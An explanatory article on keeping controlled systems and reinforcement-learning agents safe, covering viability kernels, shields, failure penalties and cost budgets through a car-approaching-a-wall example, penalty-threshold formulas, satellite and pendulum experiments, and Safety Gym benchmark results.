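# Penalties, Shields and Viability Constraints: Ways of Keeping a Controlled System Safe

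## What is being constrained: a car approaching a wall

In control engineering and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward), a safety constraint is a requirement that a system never enter certain states, whatever its task. For example, an aircraft must not fly into the ground, and a walking robot must not fall over. Designers can impose such requirements by subtracting points when the system fails, limiting how often it may fail on average, checking each action just before the system carries it out, or confining the system to states from which it can still stay safe. All of these methods face the difficulty that failure can become unavoidable some time before it happens. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall,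 which is safe if it is parked but lethal if it is moving fast.

### Braking distance and the viability kernel

A car is on a straight road that ends at a wall. Its state is the gap to the wall in metres and its speed in metres per second. In each one-second step, the controller raises the speed by 1, holds it or lowers it by 1, and then the gap shrinks by the new speed. For now the car cannot reverse. A gap of 0 or less is a crash, and the states with such a gap make up the failure set, which the system must never enter. The rule that chooses an action in each state is the policy, or controller. "Brake whenever the gap is under 20 metres, otherwise hold" is a policy, but at high speed it brakes too late to avoid a crash.

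Full braking from speed v brings the speed down to v − 1 in the first second, v − 2 in the next, and so on to 0. Before it stands still the car covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres.

Braking from speed 5 takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres. No other sequence of actions stops the car in a shorter distance, so at speed v the car can avoid the wall forever exactly when the gap is greater than v(v − 1)/2. The states that meet this condition form the viability kernel. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines the kernel in general as the set of states from which some controller avoids failure for all time. From any state outside it, every trajectory fails within a finite time.

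A related notion is the invariant set, a set of states in which a suitable choice of action can always keep the system. The standstill states (speed 0, any gap above 0) form an invariant set, since the controller can leave the car parked. The states with a gap of more than 3 metres do not, because a car at gap 4 and speed 5 leaves that set within a second whatever its controller does. The viability kernel is the largest invariant set that contains no failure states. A designer who cannot find it can use a smaller invariant set, such as the states in which full braking would stop the car at least 5 metres from the wall. The car is then just as safe but cannot use some of the road that the kernel would allow.

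### Checking against crashes and checking against the kernel

If the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second, braking at once stops it with 2 metres left. The table shows where each of the three actions leads after one second.

| Action | Next speed | Next gap | Metres that full braking then uses | Is the next state a crash? | Is the next state in the kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
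| Brake | 4 | 8 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Hold | 5 | 7 | 10 | No | No |
| Accelerate | 6 | 6 | 15 | No | No |

Holding speed leaves a gap of 7, so the car has not crashed yet. But even under full braking from there, it travels 4 metres in the first second and 3 in the next, and hits the wall. A one-step check for crashes tests an action only by the state that immediately follows, so it would allow the car to hold its speed or even accelerate. If the car holds and then brakes, the check blocks nothing until the gap is 3 and the speed 4, two seconds after the mistake. It then blocks every action, because even full braking now ends at the wall. Massiani and colleagues show more generally that a rule to stay out of the failure set at each step can become impossible to obey.

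The same one-step check, made against the kernel, forbids holding at gap 12. Checking one step is enough because from any state in the kernel, some action leads to another state in the kernel, and so on without end. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, state that a policy that starts in the kernel is safe if and only if it always chooses actions that lead back into the kernel. For the car, this means that at speed v the controller may brake if the gap exceeds v(v − 1)/2, hold if it exceeds v(v + 1)/2, and accelerate if it exceeds (v + 1)(v + 2)/2. At speed 5 these thresholds are 10, 15 and 21 metres.

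Looking further ahead for crashes is a weak remedy because a check can still allow an action that makes a crash unavoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at speed 20, 191 metres from the wall. Full braking takes 190 metres, so the car can stop with 1 metre left. If the controller holds speed for one second instead, the gap falls to 171 metres and the car can no longer stop in time. Even so, if it brakes fully from then on, it is still 2 metres from the wall fourteen seconds after the choice and crashes in the fifteenth. A check that looks fourteen steps ahead therefore finds a way to avoid a crash within that period and allows the action. A one-step check against the kernel forbids it, so the set that a check tests against matters more than the number of steps it examines.

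The time to failure is the interval between leaving the kernel and entering the failure set. With full braking it was two steps in the slow case and fourteen in the fast one, and in a system more complicated than a car the designer may not know how long it can be. A look-ahead becomes reliable once it is long enough for the car to stop within it, because standstill is itself an invariant set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on control methods that learn from data, describes safety filters that use this fact. Such a filter allows an action only if it can find a plan that starts with that action, breaks no constraint and ends in a small invariant set that the designer worked out beforehand.

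### Penalty, cost budget, shield and viability constraint

A learning algorithm needs a number to maximise. Suppose that the car earns a reward of 1 point for each metre it covers. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, braking at once from gap 12 and speed 5 earns 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.73 × 1, or about 9.0 points. If the car instead holds its speed for a second and then brakes into the wall, it earns more, 5 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 3, or about 11.0 points.

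A penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward when the system breaks a constraint. If the penalty for a crash is 10 points, discounting over two steps reduces it to 8.1, and the plan that ends at the wall falls to 2.9 points. The designer only has to know what a crash is, not where the kernel ends. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) therefore uses penalties as a relaxed form of the viability constraint for systems whose viable actions aren't known in advance. But a penalty doesn't forbid the fatal action. The best policy avoids that action only if another earns more, which depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward at stake and on the delay before the crash.

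A cost budget leaves the reward unchanged and adds an upper limit on the expected total cost of violations. Schoellig and colleagues write the limit as E[Σ c] ≤ d, where c is the cost of a violation in each step and d is the budget. With a cost of 1 for a crash and a budget of 0.01, the car may make as much progress as it can, provided it crashes on average at most once in a hundred approaches. Because the limit applies only to the average, a policy that drives into the wall on one approach in every hundred stays within the budget.

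A shield sits between the policy and the car and blocks, replaces or reweights actions at run time, leaving the reward unchanged. Control engineers call much the same device a safety filter. When the policy proposes to hold speed at gap 12, the shield can apply full braking instead. Full braking serves here as a backup controller, a simple controller that is safe from certain states and takes over when a proposed action cannot be shown safe. A shield that only checks whether the next state is a crash allows the fatal action. Cano and colleagues design shields that block an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee, and they work out this condition in advance by treating the controller and its surroundings as opponents in a game.

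A viability constraint is the requirement that every action lead back into the kernel. For a car at speed 5, the thresholds of 10, 15 and 21 metres are this constraint. A shield is one way to enforce it, and restricting the actions open to a learning algorithm is another. The designer has to know how well the brakes work and how far away the wall is. If the distance sensor reads 3 metres too high, a car that appears to be at gap 12 and speed 5 is really at gap 9, outside the kernel, and the shield will classify an action as safe when none is.

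Massiani, Heim and Trimpe prove that a constraint protecting one particular policy need not be right about every action. It has to permit the safe action closest to what the policy proposes, and exclude any unsafe actions that are as close or closer. At gap 18 and speed 5, for example, holding is safe and accelerating is not. A constraint that wrongly lists acceleration as safe in that state does no harm if the policy proposes to hold, but would lead to a crash if the policy proposes to accelerate.

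Penalties and cost budgets refer only to the crash itself. If a policy trained with them stays inside the kernel, it is because the policy learned during optimisation that an early mistake can lead to a later crash. A viability constraint or a shield built on the kernel includes that link from the start, but requires computing or learning the kernel first.

### Breaking a rule and getting back

A car cannot recover from a crash, but a system may be able to recover after breaking many other constraints. Suppose the car can also reverse, so that its speed can fall below 0 and the gap can grow, and a second rule requires it to stay at least 3 metres from the wall. A car at gap 2 and speed 1 breaks this rule. In the next second it can brake to speed 0, which leaves the gap at 2. In the second after that it can reverse at 1 metre per second, which brings it back to 3 metres, where it can stop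 and stay. This is a recoverable violation, a breach from which the system can still return to states where it can keep the constraint. A car at gap 2 and speed 3 breaks the rule by the same amount but cannot recover. Its hardest braking brings the speed to 2, so it covers the whole gap in the next second and crashes.

The seriousness of a breach therefore depends little on its size and mainly on whether the state still lies in the kernel for the graver constraint. With an empty road behind it, the car can recover from any breach of the 3-metre rule as long as its gap exceeds the braking distance, although it may first move closer to the wall. From gap 2 and speed 2, for example, it comes within 1 metre of the wall before backing away. Other states satisfy the rule but make a breach unavoidable. At gap 4 and speed 3, the car is 1 metre farther from the wall than the rule requires, but it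 needs 3 metres to stop and will come to rest 1 metre from the wall. A method that only keeps a system inside a safe set does not specify what a car already outside it should do, so recovery has to be designed separately.

### Aubin's viability theory

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed the theory of viability kernels, first for economies and living populations. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) considers consumers who share scarce goods. Their total consumption must never exceed the supply, and prices are the control that can keep it within that limit, provided no consumer spends more than he earns. In the preface to *Viability Theory*, Aubin (1991) describes viability constraints as ones a system must obey at each instant "under 'death penalty'".

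Aubin contrasted this approach with optimal control, which scores each whole trajectory and looks for the best one. He thought optimal control presupposes a decision-maker and some knowledge of the future, and he doubted both assumptions for an economy or a species. Viability theory identifies only which evolutions can continue. It needs no forecast, but it does need a description of what the system can do, just as the car's kernel depends on the strength of its brakes.

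Aubin added an inertia principle, under which a system keeps its present control until its viability is at stake. The system is then in a crisis and must either find another control or loosen the constraint. A car that follows the principle, for example, holds its speed until doing so would take it out of the kernel, and only then brakes. Its crisis comes at the edge of the kernel, well short of the wall. A car at gap 4 and speed 3 must loosen the constraint, because it can no longer keep the 3-metre rule. Its controller has to suspend that rule for a few seconds to keep the rule against crashing.

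### Why the kernel is hard to compute

One short formula describes the car's kernel because the car's motion is simple. For most systems an engineer has to compute the kernel numerically, working backwards from failure. The calculation starts with the set of crash states. The first round adds every state from which all the available actions lead to a crash, such as gap 3 at speed 4. The second adds every state from which all the actions lead into the enlarged set, such as gap 7 at speed 5. The rounds continue until one adds nothing new, and the states still outside the set are the kernel. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method in control engineering, does this calculation for systems that move continuously, usually on a grid of sample states.

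The grid quickly becomes too large. With 100 values for each variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 states, and six variables give a trillion. An aircraft that moves freely in space needs twelve variables (its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change), which give 10²⁴ states. In 2013 *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* put the practical limit of such computations at three or four variables. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts it at about six on standard hardware, so faster computers have raised the limit by two or three variables in thirteen years.

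A grid also gives only an approximate kernel, which may be too small, ruling out road the car could safely use, or too large, including states from which the car will crash. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that existing grid algorithms for viability kernels are exact only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid, and that at any finite resolution they may classify unsafe states as safe. Its proposed method errs on the cautious side at every resolution.

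A neural network can approximate the boundary of the kernel without a grid that stores every state. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. But the approximation does not automatically keep the exact kernel's guarantee. In a comparison with the true safe set, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) found that DeepReach, an earlier neural method, misclassified states on both sides of the boundary, counting some unsafe states as safe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues a weaker goal, which is to keep a learning system among states from which it can avoid failure with high probability over a fixed number of steps. The protection this gives depends on the time to failure.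 For the car at speed 20, a horizon of ten steps would still allow the fatal second.

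## Penalising failure: how large the penalty must be

In the car example, the plan that ended at the wall earned about 2 points more than braking at once. Because the crash penalty is discounted over two steps, a penalty of 2.5 points or more makes braking the better plan. Designers usually find a suitable penalty by trying several values. Massiani and colleagues proved that under certain conditions a large enough penalty always exists, and gave a formula for it.

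### When a penalty can replace a constraint

The constrained problem is to earn as much as possible without ever failing:

maximise G(x, π) over all safe policies π.

Here G(x, π) is the discounted total reward that policy π collects from a starting state x in the viability kernel. The penalised problem admits every policy and deducts points for failure:

maximise G(x, π) − p · γ^t over all policies π.

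The penalty is p, the discount factor is γ, and t is the number of steps before the system fails. A policy that never fails incurs no penalty. Failure ends the run, so the system receives no further reward or penalty.

Suppose that, from any state outside the kernel, the system fails within a fixed number of steps T, whatever it does. Then, by the theorem, there is a finite penalty threshold p* above which every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and earns as much as the best safe policy. Optimisation theorists call a penalty above this threshold exact, and some predictive controllers rely on the same idea.

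An enormous penalty doesn't make the optimal policy timid, because a safe policy never incurs it and scores the same whether the penalty is 100 points or a million. Under the optimal policy, the car would still drive up to the edge of the kernel if there were reward there.

### The formula and its proof

In discrete time the threshold is

p* = [ R_out · (1 + γ + … + γ^T) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

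- R_out is the largest reward available outside the kernel. Multiplied by the sum, it limits what the system can collect between leaving the kernel and failing.
- R_leave is the largest reward for any action that does not lead to a state in the kernel, and R_stay is the smallest reward for an action that keeps the system inside.
- V_min is the return that the best safe policy earns from the worst starting state in the kernel.
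- γ^T is the fraction of the penalty that remains after the longest possible delay.

The formula compares the best possible outcome outside the kernel with the worst possible outcome inside it. A penalty above p* is therefore always enough, but a smaller one may also be enough.

The proof rests on the value of a state, which is the highest score that any policy can obtain from it. Outside the kernel, failure comes within T steps, so the system always pays at least p · γ^T, and the value falls without limit as p rises. Inside the kernel, a safe policy is available and pays nothing, so the value cannot drop below what the best safe policy earns. Above the threshold, the following condition therefore holds:

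R_leave + γ · (highest value outside the kernel) < R_stay + γ · (lowest value inside the kernel).

For any policy that leaves the kernel, there is a second policy that acts identically until it reaches the last state before the exit, and acts safely from then on. Both collect the same reward up to that state, and by the condition the second scores more afterwards, so a policy that leaves the kernel cannot be optimal. Every optimal policy is therefore safe, never incurs the penalty, and maximises the task reward alone.

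A designer who does not know V_min can use a cruder bound. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, considered a system that stays in the failed state for ever and loses C points in each step. They showed that every optimal action is safe if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards and H is the longest time to failure. An action that leaves the kernel earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, while a safe action earns at least r_min for ever. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.106 per step, which equals a single penalty of about 10.6 points.

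### How delay weakens a penalty

Suppose every reward is 0 except for one action, which earns 1 point now and guarantees failure T steps later. The safe alternative is worth 0 and this action is worth 1 − p · γ^T, so the penalty p must exceed 1/γ^T to make the safe alternative better. The general formula gives the same threshold if one counts the time to failure from the first state outside the kernel, which the system reaches one step after the action.

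If the fatal action gains 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 2.9 points when failure comes 10 steps later and about 194 points when it comes 50 steps later. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 lowers the 50-step requirement to about 1.65 points. A penalty that has worked on one system may therefore be far too small for another that fails more slowly.

Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. If a designer can recognise such a state 10 steps after the fatal action, a penalty there needs to exceed only 2.9 points, even if the crash comes 40 steps later. But the designer must be sure that failure is unavoidable from that state, since a penalty on states inside the kernel discourages safe behaviour.

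Weaker discounting does not always help, as the paper's example of a robot on a shelf shows. The robot loses 1 point per second on the shelf, gains 1 point per second while falling, and breaks when it hits the ground. It can safely escape the losses by driving to the far end, where the reward is 0. This takes 5 seconds from the ledge at the plotted speed and shelf length. Here the formula gives exactly the smallest penalty that works. If each second of delay reduces a reward to 37 per cent of its value, the penalty must exceed 4.4 for a fall of 1 second, 13.7 for 2 seconds and 295 for 5 seconds.

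For the 1-second fall, slower discounting at first lowers the required penalty slightly, to about 4.2. As discounting slows further, the required penalty rises towards 6, because the robot gives more weight to the 5 points it will lose on the way to the far end. The discount factor also determines how the robot weighs early rewards against late ones, so a designer cannot choose it for safety alone.

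*RECREG* (2026) avoids the dilution by discounting only at unsafe states. The penalty for a failure is then the same whenever it occurs, and the optimal policy is the one with the lowest probability of ever failing. But the objective contains only this penalty, so a task reward has to be included in some other way.

### The satellite example

Massiani and colleagues also calculated penalties for a simplified satellite. Its state is its distance from the planet and how fast that distance is changing, and a thruster pushes it inward or outward. It fails by crashing at distance 1 or by losing radio contact at distance 15. They placed the states on a grid of 401 by 301 points, let the controller choose a new thrust every second, and used a discount factor of 0.6. The task is to reach and stay at distance 10, where the forces on the satellite balance.

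They looked for the penalty at which the value function is higher at every state inside the viability kernel than at any state outside it. The result depended on how they wrote the reward for the task.

| Reward | Penalty needed for separation |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 at distance 10 and speed 0, otherwise 0 | Any above 0 |
| 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
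| −1 at speeds of 2 or more, minus the square of the thrust | 136 |

If only the target state earns a reward, a doomed satellite, meaning one that is certain to fail, earns nothing because it cannot stop at the target. If every distance near 10 earns a reward, a satellite that flies through that zone too fast to avoid failure still collects some reward on the way, and the penalty must outweigh it. Under the reward in the last row, some satellites in the kernel can avoid failure only by firing the thruster and travelling fast for a while, which lowers their total reward. Their values therefore stay below those of some doomed satellites until the penalty reaches 136.

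Designers often choose denser rewards of this kind because they give a learning algorithm more frequent feedback. In this example, the denser reward raised the penalty needed for separation to more than a hundred times the largest reward. A smaller penalty might still produce safe behaviour, because a safe policy only has to choose correctly among the states it can reach next, which is a weaker requirement than separation.

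Once the values are separate, a single cut-off value distinguishes the states inside the kernel from those outside it. The cut-off is 0 for the rewards that are never negative, but it has to lie between −4.54 and −4.53 for the reward in the last row. A designer who used 0 for that reward would obtain only part of the kernel, and possibly a part in which no controller can keep the satellite.

### Random disturbances

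The theorem assumes that each action has exactly one outcome. If a gust of wind can cause failure from anywhere, no state is certain to be safe and the kernel is empty. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to disturbances if one uses a smaller kernel, containing only the states from which a policy can avoid failure under every possible disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the kernel this way. If even the smaller kernel is empty, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance, because even the best policy will sometimes fail and its score will depend on the penalty.

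Randomness also raises the penalty needed. If a detour costs 1 point and lowers the chance of a crash from 3 to 2 per cent, it pays off only when the penalty exceeds 100 points. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, proposed a general rule for tasks without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. The penalty should exceed

(R_max − R_min) · D / C,

where D is the longest expected time to the end of the task and C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. In a small simulated world with a pool of lava, they raised the probability that a random move replaces the chosen one from 0 to 0.5, and the penalty that their algorithm learned grew accordingly.

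The rule shows what the penalty depends on, but its definition of controllability, C, is too strict to use as written. C is the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, so it is 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, for example because both reach the goal by different routes. The algorithm avoids this problem with a heuristic that estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values seen during learning.

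Thomas and colleagues sketched an extension to random systems in an appendix. It fixes a tolerated risk of failure and requires every action above that risk to cause failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula yields a valid penalty only if q · γ^H is greater than the tolerated risk. With a tolerated risk of 1 per cent, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and H = 10, q must exceed 2.9 per cent. The extension therefore needs a gap between the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions. An action with a risk of 1.5 per cent breaks the condition, and nothing prevents such actions from occurring in most random systems.

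An infinite penalty removes the need to work out how large the penalty must be, but a safe policy must still exist. *The Weakest Link* (2026) applies this penalty to training language models under a cap on a running cost. If the best policy has a finite score, it has zero probability of breaking the cap. If no policy is certain to stay within the cap, every policy scores minus infinity and the optimisation cannot rank them.

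### Unbounded time to failure

Many of the smooth equations that engineers use to model motion have no finite bound T. Suppose a controller can hold a leaning pole up to a certain angle, and any excess beyond that angle doubles every second even under full effort. If the pole falls once the excess reaches 1 degree, a pole that starts with an excess of a thousandth of a degree falls in about 10 seconds, and one that starts with a millionth falls in about 20. The delay grows without limit as the starting point gets closer to the edge of the kernel, so no finite T covers all these states and the formula gives no finite penalty.

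Massiani and colleagues reply that such delays are mostly a fault of the models. A common model of walking contains states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps. Yet numerical studies of that model and similar ones found that any walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. Equations for honeybee landings likewise predict that touchdown takes infinitely long, but bees do land, because they extend their legs before reaching the surface.

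This is a reasonable defence for machines whose failures are quick, but the designer still has to find a value for T. Putting the states on a grid supplies one, because an inevitable failure in a finite system must happen within a bounded time. The satellite's grid version satisfies the assumption but its original equations do not, so the penalties of 111 and 136 apply only to that grid. A finer grid could contain states that take longer to fail.

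### Approximate learning and very large penalties

The theorem describes exactly optimal policies. A learning algorithm usually stores its estimates in a neural network, where changing the estimate for one state also changes those for similar states. A heavy penalty just outside the kernel can then lower the estimates just inside it, and an underestimated penalty outside can make a fatal action look attractive. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety under these conditions.

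Very large penalties can also discourage exploration and make the optimisation unstable, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although in theory any larger one is equally good. In experiments with simulated walking and running robots, Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty led to substantially fewer failures during training but slower progress on the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that large penalties slowed learning.

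The robots in these experiments still failed while they were learning. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues predicts ten steps ahead with a learned model of the robot's motion, and it led to far fewer failures than several methods without such a model. Their proof of safety, however, assumes that each action is judged by the worst outcome possible under the model. The version they tested uses the average prediction instead, because using the worst case made exploration too cautious. The proof therefore does not cover the version that produced these results.

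### When some risk is allowed

A penalty can replace a rule that forbids failure, but it may not be able to replace a budget that allows a small risk of failure. Massiani and colleagues show this with a system that has one safe state and one failure state. In the safe state, a safe action earns nothing and keeps the system there, while an unsafe action earns 1 point and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the budget limits the discounted risk of failure to 0.01.

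If the policy chooses the unsafe action with probability θ, its discounted risk is 0.1 · θ. The budget therefore allows θ to be at most 0.1. Since the unsafe action earns the only reward, the best permitted policy takes it exactly one time in ten. In the penalised problem, the reward arrives after one step and the penalty after two, so the policy scores

0.1 · θ · (1 − 0.1 · p).

If the penalty is below 10, the bracket is positive and the best policy always takes the unsafe action. If it is above 10, the bracket is negative and the best policy never takes it. At exactly 10, the score is 0 for every θ, so the permitted mixture is optimal, but so are the policy that always fails and the one that never fails. Algorithms that adjust the penalty during training can converge on 10, but that value alone does not determine which policy to choose.

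The difficulty is that the best policy under a budget often has to choose randomly between actions in fixed proportions, whereas a penalised problem always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. A random mixture can be optimal in the penalised problem only if its actions score equally, and then the proportions don't affect the score. A limit of zero avoids this difficulty because it removes every action that leaves the kernel, which gives an ordinary optimisation problem with fewer states and actions.

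### Keeping more actions available

An optimal policy that is safe without disturbances may take the system along the edge of the kernel, where one wrong action makes failure unavoidable. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, Trimpe and two colleagues, 2025) examines entropy regularisation, a common training technique that can move the policy away from the edge. The technique encourages unpredictable actions by adding a bonus to the reward, equal to the entropy of the policy's choice multiplied by a number called the temperature. Entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of the number of actions, if all actions are equally likely.

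A safe policy can randomise only over viable actions, those that lead back into the kernel. At speed 5 and gap 12, the car has one viable action, so its entropy is 0. At gap 18 it can brake or hold, so its entropy can reach 0.69. Beyond 21 metres all three actions are viable and the maximum is 1.10. The entropy bonus therefore makes states near the kernel's edge less attractive. Because the policy maximises a discounted sum over the future, the bonus also lowers the value of actions that lead towards those states. A higher temperature strengthens the effect but worsens performance on the task.

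The paper proves that penalties can still approximate the constraint, but only up to a tolerance. Under entropy regularisation, an optimal policy gives each action a probability that depends exponentially on its value, so a finite penalty can make the probability of a fatal action very small but not zero. For any tolerance δ > 0, there is a finite penalty beyond which the policy gives each fatal action a probability of at most δ and behaves almost like the solution of the constrained problem.

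The penalty used in the proof grows linearly with the temperature, and each tenfold reduction of δ adds a fixed amount to it. The tolerance applies to each choice separately, so the risk accumulates. A policy that gives a fatal action a probability of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance of taking a fatal action at least once. The designer can avoid this after training by always applying the most probable action. The paper proves that this is safe once δ is small enough, because a fatal action can then never be the most probable one.

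To test whether that policy also withstands disturbances, the researchers trained policies without noise and then added random disturbances to their actions. In the pendulum task, a weak motor had to keep a pendulum within 90 degrees of upright, while the reward encouraged an angle of 40 degrees that the motor couldn't hold. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot had to move forward without falling. The table shows how often the policies avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 trials each. The highest noise level in each task is as strong as the largest action the controller can take.

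| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Pendulum, noise 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 helped greatly in both tasks. Raising it further to 1.0 helped little or not at all in most columns, and it made the hopper fail more often in the tests without noise. The hopper's results also varied widely between training runs. The paper gives the hopper's failure penalty as 500 in the task description and 300 in the list of settings, so the exact balance between penalty and temperature is uncertain for that task.

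In another experiment, a simulated walker had to pass a cliff, and no fixed penalty kept it from falling once the temperature was high enough. A walker that had fallen kept collecting the entropy bonus at the bottom, where all its actions were equally harmless. The robust policies also earned less. The pendulum stayed closer to upright and farther from its target, and the hopper moved more slowly and, in some runs at high temperatures, learned to stand still.

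## Cost budgets and learned safe sets in the Safety Gym simulator

A designer who uses a fixed penalty must choose its size before training and finds out only afterwards how often the system fails. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure then adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

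### Robots, tasks and costs

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides on a plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. A robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. The obstacles are hazards (circles on the ground that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has one version with few obstacles and one with many, making 18 versions, and nine more have no obstacles. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

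The simulator reports the reward and the cost separately. By default, the cost is 1 in any step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An unsafe step does not end the episode, which always lasts 1,000 steps, so the total cost measures how long the robot acts unsafely. Many violations in Safety Gym are recoverable, since a robot that has entered a hazard can drive out again.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

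*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced the simulator, proposed the constrained Markov decision process as the standard way to state such problems. A Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a cost budget, the limit E[Σ c] ≤ d from the first section.

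In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set d to 25, which allows a robot to be unsafe in 2.5 per cent of its steps on average.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem with a penalty that changes during training. It looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d),

where J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of policy π. The number λ, called the multiplier, is the penalty for one unsafe step. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current penalty and correcting the penalty by the rule

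λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d)),

with a small step size η. Suppose η is 0.01 and the robot currently averages 65 unsafe steps per episode. The multiplier then rises by 0.4, which makes unsafe steps less attractive. If the average later drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1 and the policy can pursue more reward. The multiplier stops changing when the average cost equals the budget, or when it reaches 0 because the robot stays under the budget anyway.

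### How an average hides severe episodes

With a budget of 25, a policy that is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that has no unsafe steps in nineteen episodes out of twenty and 500 in the twentieth, because it also averages 25. The Lagrangian method therefore does not favor the first policy over the second.

Other constraints distinguish the two policies. A chance constraint might require that at most 1 per cent of episodes exceed 25 unsafe steps. The first policy meets this constraint, but the second does not, because 5 per cent of its episodes exceed 25. A designer could also limit the average amount by which episodes exceed 25, which is 0 for the first policy and 23.75 for the second.

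A very small budget does make unsafe steps unlikely in any one episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), state that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. With a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, the probability that an episode contains one is therefore at most 1%. A budget of 25 gives no such protection, because every episode may contain unsafe steps.

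### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on the 18 tasks with obstacles. Two, PPO and TRPO, are standard methods that maximise reward and ignore cost. Two more add a Lagrangian multiplier to these methods. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), searches close to the current policy for the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and calculates the penalty from scratch at each update.

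The table shows averages relative to PPO, taken at the end of training except for the cost rate, which covers all of training. The excess cost is the amount by which the robots' cost exceeded the budget.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
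| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget, while CPO exceeded it on almost every task. This contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, and Ray and colleagues attributed the excess to errors in the approximations CPO makes at each update. However, the 2019 experiments left out a learned failure predictor that the original experiments had used. The comparison also relied on three training runs per task and hand-tuned settings.

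Keeping to the budget greatly reduced the reward. TRPO with a multiplier earned about half of PPO's reward on the tasks with fewer obstacles and 15 per cent on the crowded ones. Doggo learned to walk well without a constraint, but with a multiplier it earned at most 5 per cent of PPO's reward. The robots also kept violating the constraints during training, since algorithms of this kind learn which events are unsafe only after those events occur.

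These results are now a historical baseline. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a later suite, which includes tasks for several robots, tasks with only camera images as input, and a library of 16 algorithms. In their table of published methods, Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee, during or after training, for CPO or the two Lagrangian algorithms of 2019.

### Learning the worst point of the future

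In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argued for constraining the worst point of a trajectory instead of its total cost. Their example was a driver, who has to keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average. Their method learns which states are safe in the long run, and so approximates the viability kernel from experience.

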